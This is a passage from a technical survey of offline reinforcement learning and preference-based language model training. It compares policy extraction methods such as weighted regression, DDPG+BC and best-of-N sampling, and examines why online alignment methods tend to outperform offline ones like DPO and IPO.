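If pulling the drawer has a Q of 0.9 and leads to a state worth 0.8, then at γ = 0.99 the implied reward is 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.108. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and fits Q directly to the comparisons. The version in the main experiments learns V with the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning, then fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood, so the policy's loss uses only recorded actions.

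Comparisons of equal-length clips do not determine the overall level of the Q-values, so IPL also penalises the square of the rewards that Q implies. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward leaves these comparisons unchanged but adds 10 to every Q-value in an endless task with γ = 0.99. Without the penalty, IPL's score on one Hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and its success rate at moving a can fell from 57.6 to 13.8 per cent.

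Over eight datasets with human preferences, IPL averaged 79.2, the same as Preference Transformer, which had over ten times as many parameters. Hejna and Sadigh's version of P-IQL averaged 83.7, while an earlier implementation had averaged 67.6. That 16.1-point difference is much larger than the 4.5 points separating IPL from the new P-IQL, so careful tuning mattered more here than removing the reward model. IPL's results varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the new P-IQL.

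Kang and colleagues propose OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization), which represents the preference as an input to the policy. An encoder turns each recording into a vector z, and a policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the recording from its vector. A second loss trains a vector z* to lie closer to the vectors of preferred recordings than to those of rejected ones, and also adjusts the encoder. At deployment the robot follows π(a | s, z*). However, z* need not match the vector of any recording, and if it lies far from all of them, the policy has to extrapolate.

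DPPO first trains a predictor of people's choices between whole segments, uses it to label the rest of the log, and trains the policy on those labels with a contrastive loss. It has done well on pen handling, but Taranovic and colleagues got poor results from it on Meta-World. The trained policy opened the drawer in 9 per cent of attempts with 50 comparisons and 13 per cent with 500, although three of the four policies that produced the log succeeded in more than 60 per cent. It opened the door in 15 per cent of attempts with either number of comparisons. More comparisons hardly helped, which suggests that a shortage of labels was not the main problem, although poorly chosen settings for the method could produce the same pattern.

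### A squared loss on pairs of actions

A logistic loss depends on which option people preferred but not on how strongly they preferred it. If every judge prefers the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio of that response's probability to the other's grows. A squared loss can train the policy toward a specific ratio if there is a number for the strength of the preference.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (BPR), apply this idea to ordinary offline control, without human comparisons. They first fit a model of the recorded behaviour, μ. Then, for pairs of actions in the same state, they train the policy so that

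log π(a₁ | s) − log π(a₂ | s) ≈ Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) + log μ(a₁ | s) − log μ(a₂ | s)

This equation is the target at the default setting, and the loss is proportional to the squared difference between its two sides. As in DPO, the normalising terms cancel. If μ gives two actions equal probability and their Q-values differ by 1, the policy should choose the better action about 2.7 times as often as the other, and the loss rises if the ratio goes above that. The policy that satisfies every such equation is proportional to μ exp(Q), which is the target of advantage-weighted regression at β = 1.

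BPR reaches that target differently, by drawing both actions of each pair from the current policy. If the policy begins to favour an unrecorded action, that action will appear in the pairs, so its probability is constrained, unlike in DPO. But Q and the behaviour model must then score actions that the log may not contain, which weighted maximum likelihood avoids. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt report leading results on the D4RL locomotion and Ant Maze datasets and on tasks with camera images. They also report that BPR beat competing methods by a substantial margin on four of six datasets when it used a value function that estimates only the recorded behaviour's returns, which is more stable to learn.

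## How much of the value function the weighted update uses (2024–2026)

Weighted maximum likelihood uses the value function only to rate recorded actions. A Q network also predicts how the value would change if an action changed slightly, but the weighted update does not use that prediction. Since 2024, several studies have measured how much this reduces performance by keeping the value function fixed and changing only policy extraction, the step that turns a value function into a policy.

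### Three ways to extract a policy

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared advantage-weighted regression with two rivals. DDPG+BC combines the Q-maximising update of DDPG with behavioural cloning:

maximise the average of Q(s, m(s)) + α log π(a | s)

Here a is the recorded action, m(s) is the mean of the policy's actions and α sets the imitation strength. The first term pushes the policy's action in the direction that increases Q, and the second pulls it back towards the recorded action. The other competing method trains a policy by plain imitation, draws N actions from it and picks the one with the highest Q.

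Suppose a log contains equal numbers of pulls of 1, 2 and 3 newtons from the same state, and Q rises by 0.1 per newton. At β = 0.1, the weighted update fits a mean pull of about 2.6 newtons, and no value of β raises the mean above 3. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1, the DDPG+BC optimum is 2 + 0.1/α, which is 3 newtons at α = 0.1 and 4 newtons at α = 0.05. If the imitation policy is a Gaussian fitted to the recorded pulls, the best of 32 samples averages about 3.7 newtons, because the Gaussian extends beyond the strongest recorded pull. DDPG+BC and best-of-32 sampling do better than the weighted update if stronger pulls are in fact better, but worse if a pull of 4 newtons makes the gripper slip.

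### Fifteen settings out of sixteen

Park and colleagues used eight environments and learned values in two ways in each. One was implicit Q-learning (IQL), and the other estimated the value of the behaviour policy with either SARSA (the value step of the one-step method) or contrastive RL (a method for tasks with changing goals). None of these methods uses the policy being trained, so all three extraction methods could use the same value function. The researchers also varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately, which took 15,488 training runs. If extra policy data raises the score and extra value data doesn't, the policy step limits performance.

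The table gives scores averaged over all data amounts. In each cell, the first number is for IQL values and the second is for behaviour values.

| Environment | Weighted update | DDPG+BC | Best of N samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, changing goals | 51 / 37 | 58 / 58 | 58 / 51 |
| Ant Maze, one goal | 12 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 24 / 0 |
| Kitchen | 80 / 79 | 86 / 83 | 75 / 73 |
| ExORL walker | 99 / 94 | 191 / 193 | 140 / 125 |
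| ExORL cheetah | 71 / 78 | 101 / 131 | 77 / 89 |
| D4RL Hopper | 53 / 56 | 52 / 61 | 43 / 50 |
| D4RL Walker | 73 / 79 | 81 / 84 | 68 / 81 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 / 13 | 20 / 16 | 14 / 15 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat the weighted update in all 16 settings except the robot arm with IQL values. On the ExORL walker, replacing IQL with SARSA changed the weighted update's score by only 5 points, while replacing the weighted update with DDPG+BC nearly doubled the score. The value function mattered more in the maze with one goal, where every extraction method scored zero with SARSA values.

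Most of the difference comes from the ExORL logs, which record undirected exploration and contain few good actions for the task. On these logs, DDPG+BC averaged 154 and the weighted update averaged 86. In the other 12 settings, DDPG+BC averaged 51, while the weighted update and choosing among samples both averaged 46. The case against the weighted update is therefore much stronger for logs of undirected exploration than for logs of fairly competent behaviour.

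The reported scores are for whichever β, α or N scored best with each amount of data. Finding that setting requires running the policies, which somebody with only a log cannot do. The choice matters particularly for DDPG+BC. In the maze with changing goals, the amount of policy data limited its score when α was large, and the amount of value data limited it when α was small. The intermediate setting α = 1 gave strong results throughout, even with only 100,000 recorded steps. Policy data limited the weighted update at every temperature tested.

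### Why the weighted update falls behind

One of Park and colleagues' three explanations is that the weighted update can only reproduce recorded actions or averages of them, whereas DDPG+BC can move slightly beyond them to increase Q. On the ExORL walker, the weighted policy's actions stayed near the middle of the range, while DDPG+BC's spread further out. Even β = 0.01 did not produce a good weighted policy.

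Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. With 100,000 steps from the maze and β = 1/3, the weighted policy overfitted severely, with its loss on held-out data rising well above its training loss. DDPG+BC does not have this problem because it weights every recorded state equally.

The last explanation is that exponential weights are always positive, so the update pushes up the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones. When a state has several recorded actions, raising the probability of one leaves less for the others, because the probabilities must sum to 1. But a state in continuous control usually has only one recorded action, so a network flexible enough to memorise the log can fit an action with a weight of 0.01 as exactly as one with a weight of 100, and the result is plain imitation.

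They advise avoiding value-weighted cloning and always using DDPG+BC. They acknowledge that the study covers only continuous actions. The advice does not transfer directly to language models, because a token cannot be moved slightly in the direction that increases Q. In the closest comparison for text, by Snell and colleagues, adjusting token probabilities directly with Q did only slightly better than the best weighted fit.

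### Failures in unrecorded states

Weights on actions cannot help in states missing from the log. To find out how often this is the main difficulty, Park and colleagues took IQL policies trained offline on six D4RL tasks and trained them further online. During online training, they measured the squared distance between the policy's action and a trained expert's in three sets of states: states in the training data, held-out states from the same log, and states the policy itself visited.

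In many of the tasks, online training reduced the error only in the states the policy visited, and the errors on training and held-out states often stayed flat while the score rose. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of the score. This suggests that the offline policies had already learned about as much as they could in familiar states and failed mainly in unfamiliar ones. The measure is imperfect because a policy that opens the drawer differently but equally well still counts as far from the expert.

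The researchers collected logs from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added. Performance generally improved as the noise brought in more states, even though the recorded actions became worse. The representation of states also mattered. When the researchers passed the position coordinates in a maze through an invertible function, which loses no information, plain imitation scored very differently. The two versions had nearly the same error on training and held-out states, but their errors differed on the states the policy visited.

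For a log that nobody can extend, they propose correcting each action as the policy runs:

a ← a + (step size) × (gradient of Q with respect to a)

If the policy proposes a pull of 2.6 newtons, Q rises by 0.1 per newton and the step size is 5, the correction adds 0.5 newtons and the arm pulls with 3.1. The correction needs no retraining and improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks tested, often by a wide margin. It assumes that Q generalises to the new state better than the policy does.

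### Imitating improved actions

A weighted update can also go beyond the recorded actions if it imitates altered copies of them, as in the 2025 method of Mao and colleagues. An auxiliary network proposes a small change δ to each recorded action, and the policy minimises

exp((Q(s, a + δ) − V(s))/β) × (squared distance between the policy's action and a + δ)

In the drawer example, if each pull may change by up to half a newton, the policy imitates pulls of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 newtons, so its mean can rise to 3.5.

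The permitted change is larger for worse recorded actions, which allows a wider search for something better. In the basic form, the limit is ε exp(−A/β′), where A is the action's advantage and β′ is a separate temperature. With ε = 0.1 and β′ = 1, an action with an advantage of −1 may move by up to 0.27, and one with an advantage of +1 by up to 0.04. The implementation replaces the strict limit with a penalty on the size of δ.

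Mao and colleagues argue that value estimates for actions close to a recorded one are fairly reliable, and they bound how much a Q network's output can differ between two actions a given distance apart. The bound applies to an idealised, very wide network. In experiments that mixed expert and random data, the method's lead over other methods grew as the share of expert data fell, which fits the pattern in the ExORL results. The altered actions also enter the targets for V, so the gains do not come from policy extraction alone.

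### Flow policies and choosing among samples

The other line of work lets the policy represent a wider range of action distributions. A flow policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small learned steps, so it can represent several separate groups of good actions. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduced FQL and built flow versions of the weighted update and of direct Q-maximisation that differ from FQL only in how they extract the policy. Differentiating Q through all the small steps is slow and often unstable, so FQL trains a second network that produces the action in one step. *Value Flows* (2025) chooses the best of several samples for offline training and switches to a Q-maximising loss with an imitation term for online fine-tuning.

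Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, gave every extraction method a flow policy and the same IQL value function. They tested 20 manipulation tasks from OGBench, with data from scripted play towards random goals, and six from OCBench, with data resembling human demonstrations. The exponentially weighted update and the yes-or-no advantage filter still did poorly compared with the stronger Q-maximising methods, especially on long tasks, so a more flexible policy did not remove the disadvantage Park and colleagues had found. Choosing among enough samples beat all the earlier methods on the play data but was less competitive on the demonstration-like data.

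Their own method, Advantage Guidance, aims at the same exponential policy as advantage-weighted regression but reaches it without weights. They train a flow policy that takes a desired advantage y as an additional input. When it generates an action, they add the difference between its outputs for a high value y⁺ and a low value y⁻. If the labels are true advantages plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

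log π(a | s, y⁺) − log π(a | s, y⁻) = (y⁺ − y⁻) A(s, a)/σ² + a term that does not depend on a

Adding w times this difference to log μ(a | s) therefore gives the exponential policy with β = σ²/(w(y⁺ − y⁻)). With σ = 1, w = 1 and labels of 2 and 0, β is 0.5.

Advantage Guidance outperformed the weighted update on both benchmarks, so the exponential target cannot be the whole problem. It probably did better because it gets more information from Q in each state. During training, it samples extra actions from the imitation policy and scores them, and performance improved up to about seven extra actions per state. In-sample learning avoids unseen actions like these.

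*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing among samples on 30 OGBench tasks. The table gives percentage success rates, averaged over five goals in each environment. The third column is for a flow policy trained jointly with an IQL value function.

| Environment | Imitation alone | Policy trained with IQL | Best of N imitated actions |
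|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, large | 25 | 31 | 34 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 7 | 19 | 50 |
| Ant soccer | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 |
| Scene | 31 | 64 | 71 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 1 | 28 | 84 |

Using too few or too many samples can lower success. In a separate test with two cubes, the success rate rose from 5 per cent with one sample to 69 per cent with two and 77 per cent with four, then fell to 62 per cent with 32. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a good action, but also of finding one whose value Q overestimates.

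Lin and colleagues also measured how often a trained policy leaves the region that contains 95 per cent of an imitation policy's actions. The rate was 6.8 per cent for imitation itself, 16.8 per cent for Q-maximisation with an imitation term and 31.3 per cent for advantage-weighted regression. The weighted policy therefore moved away from common behaviour. It may still have stayed near the data, because sufficiently rare recorded actions also lie outside the region, and the weights are meant to pick out the good ones. The measurement does not distinguish these from actions unlike any in the log.

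### Distant goals

The weights also have less effect when the goal is far away. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and a bad action adds two steps. With 10 steps to go, the good action's Q is higher by 0.018, and at β = 0.1 its weight is 1.20 times that of the bad one. With 200 steps to go, the difference is 0.0027 and the ratio is 1.03, so the update is almost plain imitation.

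Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, point to this shrinking difference and to a second loss of information. Many different actions can lead to the same distant state, so a distant goal gives less information about which action to take now. They trained policies on goals at various distances and tested them with a planner that always supplied a nearby subgoal. Imitation policies were much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training had included distant goals. Policies that used a value function declined less, and how much less depended on the extraction method and the type of policy.

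One solution is to weight larger pieces of behaviour instead of single actions. An earlier method, SAW, trains a policy for distant goals to imitate a policy for nearby waypoints. It weights each recorded waypoint exponentially by how much closer it is to the goal. In the example with 200 steps to go, a waypoint 25 steps nearer raises the value by 0.038, about 14 times the difference between the two single actions. The new method, S²AW, also trains the long-range policy to react to changes in the state the way the short-range policy does. The table gives success rates on OGBench, and its first three columns come from earlier papers.

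| Task | Behavioural cloning | IQL | SAW | S²AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, giant | 0 | 0 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid maze, giant | 0 | 0 | 35 | 39 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 2 | 95 | 9 | 15 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 41 |

A strong method can thus still use exponential weights if it applies them to waypoints instead of single actions. The smaller puzzle is a notable exception, and the four-cube task remains almost unsolved.

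### Values learned from preferences

Park et al., Mao et al., Zhou and Levine, and Lin et al. all used rewards that came with the task, so none of them tested whether the ranking of extraction methods holds when the reward comes from human comparisons. There is reason to doubt that it would.

Suppose people preferred the recordings with firm pulls only because the gripper was better placed in them. The reward model may still assign higher reward to firmer pulls, so that Q rises by 0.1 per newton. The weighted update then moves the mean pull from 2 newtons to 2.6, a harmless change within the recorded range. DDPG+BC with α = 0.02 moves it to 7 newtons, a force that nobody recorded or judged. IQL learns its values without using the policy, so a wrong value at 7 newtons cannot spread to other states, but the robot will still act on that value.

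Choosing among N samples from the imitation policy limits the damage differently. An action must appear among the samples to be chosen, so it can become at most N times as probable as it is under the imitation policy. With 32 samples, an action that the imitation policy takes 1 time in 1,000 can be chosen at most 3.2 per cent of the time. Uncapped exponential weights at β = 0.1 allow far larger increases, so by this measure a badly overrated recorded action is more dangerous under the weighted update than under sampling.

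DTR, Tu and colleagues' method, maximises a preference-learned Q with an imitation term, but it also differs from P-IQL in other ways, so its lead over P-IQL may not come from the extraction step. A direct test would train one value function on preference-learned rewards and apply all three extraction methods to it. Exploratory logs would be preferable for this test because the weighted update lost the most on them and a constant reward alone cannot produce a good score there.

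## Offline and online training compared (2024–2026)

With language models, offline and online training can start from the same human judgments of paired responses. An offline method such as DPO trains the policy on the recorded pairs. An online method first fits a reward model to those pairs. The policy then generates new responses and trains on scores from the reward model, without people judging the new responses.

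Online training usually produces better models than offline training, but researchers disagree about why. In robotics, a new attempt provides information about the environment, such as whether a drawer opens. Generating a new response with a language model provides no such information, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. The responses are scored by a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, fitting that model can lose information about what people want but cannot add any.

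### The same loss with old and new responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares policies trained online and offline with the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), so that the policy updates differ only in where the responses come from. Like DPO, IPO uses g, the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred response y⁺'s probability to the rejected response y⁻'s. DPO applies a logistic loss to βg, while IPO minimises (βg − ½)². At β = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero when g = 5, where the probability ratio is 148 times the starting model's.

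To avoid collecting human judgments of every new policy, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons and treated its labels as ground truth. They relabeled the recorded pairs with this model and trained the offline policy directly on them. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to evaluate the policy's new responses. They also used the golden model to evaluate the finished policies by comparing their responses with those of a fixed baseline.

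Long training or weak regularisation takes a policy further from its starting point, so comparing online and offline training at one arbitrary stopping point could mislead. The researchers therefore plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally had a higher win rate at equal divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness.

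More careful tuning of the online runs probably does not explain the difference. The researchers used one set of hyperparameters for online training, but pooled offline results from several learning rates, β values and training lengths. However, online training used more computation.

### Coverage and the quality of the data

New responses might help because they are more varied than the recorded ones. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained another policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because both policies start from the same point and receive the same batches. Training on the same pairs in random order hardly improved on training with the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, where the offline policy came much closer to the online one. Slight shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling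 lowered the win rate. With this loss, a response seems to be most useful while the policy in training is still similar to the policy that generated it.

Offline training might also do worse because the recorded responses are poor. To test this, the researchers generated new pairs with the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting model. In theory, IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data, but this result assumes that the policy assigns nonzero probability to every response.

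The earlier DPO example with three responses suggests that the problem arises when the starting model would almost never write either response in a pair. A loss that compares only those two responses then does little to constrain what the model does write. In further tests, offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair. Making the two responses differ more in quality did not help by itself.

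### Better at choosing, worse at writing

A policy can also classify preference pairs by choosing the response that has gained more probability relative to the starting model. Offline policies classified about 60 to 70 per cent of the recorded pairs correctly. Online policies stayed at or slightly below 50 per cent, the level of chance, yet they generated better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate, so accuracy on the recorded pairs is not a reliable way to pick the policy that generates the best responses.

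A policy can classify response pairs correctly and still generate poor responses, because the loss depends only on the difference, g, between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 and that of the rejected response falls by 15. Then g = 5, the classification is correct and the IPO loss at β = 0.1 is zero. But the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less probable, and the lost probability has gone to other responses that may be worse. Tang and colleagues found that the recorded preferred responses became less probable in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones.

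In online training, a response that gains probability soon appears in a new pair, where the preference model can evaluate it. The pairs change with the policy, which may be why online policies never became good at classifying the old pairs. These policies also ranked their own responses no better than chance, so even the better policies were far from the theoretical optimum, which would rank those responses correctly.

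### Copying the preferred response

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap between offline and online training came from the contrast between two responses in the loss, which allows the probabilities of both to fall. They used a loss called Best-of-2, which maximises the log-probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. This was their closest test to weighted maximum likelihood, since it amounts to giving the preferred response a weight of 1 and the rejected one a weight of 0.

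The gap remained on summarisation and helpfulness. On Chat Arena, offline copying did about as well as online copying, and slightly better at high KL divergence. Offline copying of the preferred responses in the shuffled online data closely matched online copying, although the same data had helped little with IPO. For weighted likelihood, the main problem therefore seems to be which responses the log contains, much more than the order in which the learner sees them. Obtaining such a log, however, requires online training.

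Suppose a judge ranks responses consistently and the policy fits its training data exactly. If the starting model wrote the pairs in the original log, a policy trained to copy the winners writes responses as good as the better of two attempts by the starting model, and another pass over the same pairs changes nothing. If the new policy then writes new pairs and is trained on their winners, its responses are as good as the best of four attempts by the starting model. After five rounds in total, they are as good as the best of 32. A learner could in theory imitate the best of 32 from the original log by weighting the responses more selectively, but the effective sample size would be only about 6 per cent of the log. Online training avoids that loss by generating new examples in each round.

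Tang and colleagues also tried larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly with size. On two of three tasks, offline training on the shuffled online data closed more of the gap as the policies grew. These models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold at the largest sizes.

### Does the KL penalty explain the gap?

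*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difference to how each method keeps the policy near its starting point. Online training measures the KL divergence on responses that the current policy generates, so its penalty, unlike DPO's, also covers responses absent from the logged data.

DPO can provably fail even when it predicts rewards almost perfectly on recorded responses. Suppose the starting model writes only two responses, and DPO's implied reward is 0.01 too low for both. Comparisons cannot reveal the error, because the difference between the two rewards is still correct. At β = 0.1, each response receives e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of the probability it should have. The other 10 per cent can go to a third response that the starting model never writes, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

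The online policy maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, so it must score at least as well on this measure as the starting model, μ. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the reward can rise by at most 2R, which gives

KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ 2R/β

Their guarantee for online training therefore requires coverage only of policies within this distance, while DPO requires coverage of every policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is not enough by itself because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, a policy can stay within it and still make rare responses far more probable.

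This explanation led to a hybrid method, HyPO. It trains on recorded pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates from the policy's new responses. HyPO needs neither labels for these responses nor a reward model. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
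| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

New responses can thus help even without scores, which supports the coverage explanation. But HyPO's win rates were still lower than those reported in earlier work for PPO, the standard online algorithm, in a similar set-up. Better control of the KL divergence probably accounts for only part of the gap.

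### Pushing down bad responses

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, emphasise how training moves probability from one response to another. They found that sampling from the current policy generally improves results, and that directly lowering the probability of certain responses, which they call a negative gradient, also helps. Offline maximum likelihood does neither, and it shifts probability between particular responses more slowly.

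If every recorded answer to a question is bad, weighted maximum likelihood with positive weights can only copy the least bad one. A negative gradient moves probability away from all of them, but the answers that gain probability may be no better. Checking this requires sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model.

The advantage of online training also depends on where the best responses lie relative to the recorded data. Tang and colleagues note that Tajwar and colleagues found no clear gain from online training when the responses that the reward model rated highest were already within the range of that data.

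### Judging may be easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first prove that offline and online training give the same policy under ideal conditions. Mainly, the reward models must be able to represent exactly the same reward functions as the policies, where a policy's implied reward for a response is the log-probability it assigns to that response. Training must also find the exact optimum. The theorem then holds regardless of how many comparisons the dataset contains or which responses they cover.

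Their experiments came close to these conditions but still showed a gap between online and offline training. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both offline and online. The policy and the reward model had the same architecture apart from one added layer, started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO scored 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO, and the difference stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

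Swamy and colleagues argue that the KL penalty cannot explain the whole gap, because both versions used the same one. DPO's penalty acts through the responses in its training data, which come from the policy itself in the online version. The same formula can therefore restrain the online policy more effectively, which weakens this argument. A stronger test used only responses from the starting model, with labels from GPT-4o. After offline DPO on these pairs, a round of online training still improved results, so a mismatch between the dataset and the starting model was not the only cause of the gap.

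Another experiment tested whether online training benefits simply from having more examples. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate new pairs barely changed the win rate.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a few comparisons may be enough to learn that a route should reach the goal without crossing walls, but learning the policy directly requires comparisons that identify the best direction in every part of the maze. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can learn the rule first. Online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule, whereas offline training searches among all policies.

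In their experiments, separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as classifiers. Reward models that predicted preferences more accurately also picked better summaries from a set of samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries does not require a very complex function.

Two further experiments made judging about as hard as writing. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, and online training improved the win rate by only about one point. The second scored full summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference. A judge needs the reference to compute this score, and a writer who has the reference can copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

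These results support the explanation but could have other causes. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than full ones, so the recorded pairs cover a larger share of them, and the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot see the reference may give poor labels, and training on poor labels would be unlikely to help whichever explanation is correct. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

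### Weighting old pairs by the current policy

Recorded pairs may be less useful when they differ from what the policy would write, so a learner can give more weight to the pairs most similar to the policy's own responses. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derive such a method from a hypothetical procedure in which the current policy writes two responses and the learner keeps the pair only if the dataset contains a label for it. Each recorded pair would then appear in proportion to π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x).

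This product is far too small and variable for long responses, so weighted preference optimisation (WPO) uses an average over tokens. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by w(y⁺)w(y⁻), where

w(y) = exp((1/n) Σₜ log[π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)²])

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, v runs over the vocabulary, and each probability depends on the prompt and the text so far. The denominator is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the ratio is 1 for all of them. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the ratios are 1.10 and 0.12. A low ratio therefore means that a token is unlikely compared with those the policy usually generates at that point, not merely that many continuations were possible. These weights measure how closely a response resembles what the policy would generate, whereas advantage weights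 measure how good the response is.

The table shows win rates against GPT-4-turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. Other models wrote all the training responses for the first row, while the starting model and GPT-4-turbo wrote those for the second.

| Training responses | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, WPO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models only | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
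| Starting model and GPT-4-turbo | 37.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Changing the responses improved DPO by 16 to 17 points, while the weights added 2 to 6. Much of the larger gain may come from GPT-4-turbo, which wrote some of the new responses, labelled them all, and supplied the answers the benchmark uses for comparison. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap with training on the policy's own responses.

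Training only on the starting model's responses did not always help, however. Llama did better than when trained on other models' responses, but Mistral did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the lower quality of its starting responses. Weighting each pair only by the probability of its rejected response gave most of WPO's benefit, while weighting only by that of the preferred response usually did worse than DPO. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' emphasis on negative gradients, because lowering a response's probability has little effect if the policy would never generate it.

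The gains on chat instructions did not extend to arithmetic. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, Llama scored 75.8 before preference training. After training on the mixed responses in the second row, it scored 75.1 with DPO and 66.7 with WPO.

### Schedules between offline and online

A learner can also refresh its data periodically. Iterative DPO generates a large batch of responses with the latest policy, trains on it and repeats. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies a finer schedule, semi-online DPO, which updates the model that generates the responses once every s training steps. At s = 1 training is fully online, and larger s brings it closer to offline training. If s = 10, the same copy of the policy can generate responses for ten updates, so generation need not wait for each update to finish.

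Tang and colleagues found that slightly shuffling the online data did not lower performance, which suggests that a moderate delay may do little harm. DPO suits schedules with a delay because it can use responses from an older policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an online algorithm, requires responses from the current policy, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes GRPO's use with older data as poorly understood.

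In practice, training often combines fixed and new data. Developers first fine-tune a language model on fixed demonstrations and then train it online, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that the most capable models almost always used a reward model followed by online training. They added that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learn from their own samples. Offline training can also provide a starting point for control tasks. For example, implicit Q-learning improved with online fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm effectively becomes online if developers keep replacing its dataset with new responses.

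### Computation and errors in the reward model

Online training has to generate and score text throughout. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues generated 25 summaries for every post, and the algorithm discarded most of them after ranking. PPO also needs a reward model and a value network, while DPO needs only the policy and a reference model. The comparisons by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues don't show which method is better for a fixed computing budget.

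Online training also gives the policy more chances to exploit mistakes in the reward model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the recorded responses. The preference model took two responses as input, and its output tended to be biased towards one position in the pair. Some bias remained even though the researchers had randomised the order during its training, and online training easily exploited it, so they had to run the model on both orders and compare the results.

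Offline training also carries this danger. The offline policies' win rates peaked and then fell, because a finite set of comparisons is an imperfect guide too. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes through the same comparisons, DPO moved further from the starting model than HyPO did.

### Repeating a training run

With a fixed dataset, researchers can inspect the training examples in advance and reuse them. Online data depend on the policy, so a small early change can alter every later batch. When Tang and colleagues tried to reproduce an online run from its saved data, missing one or two batches or splitting the same text into different tokens made the learning curves diverge sharply.

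Offline training makes the data repeatable, but does not necessarily reproduce every detail of the trained model. In runs on identical data, the losses initially agreed to within about 0.1 per cent, but small numerical differences in the hardware accumulated and became visible by the end. The final policies still performed similarly.

### Actions during training

Developers can delete a chatbot's training responses before anyone reads them, but a language model that runs code or uses outside services while it trains can cause damage during training, as a robot can. Offline training avoids this risk until deployment.

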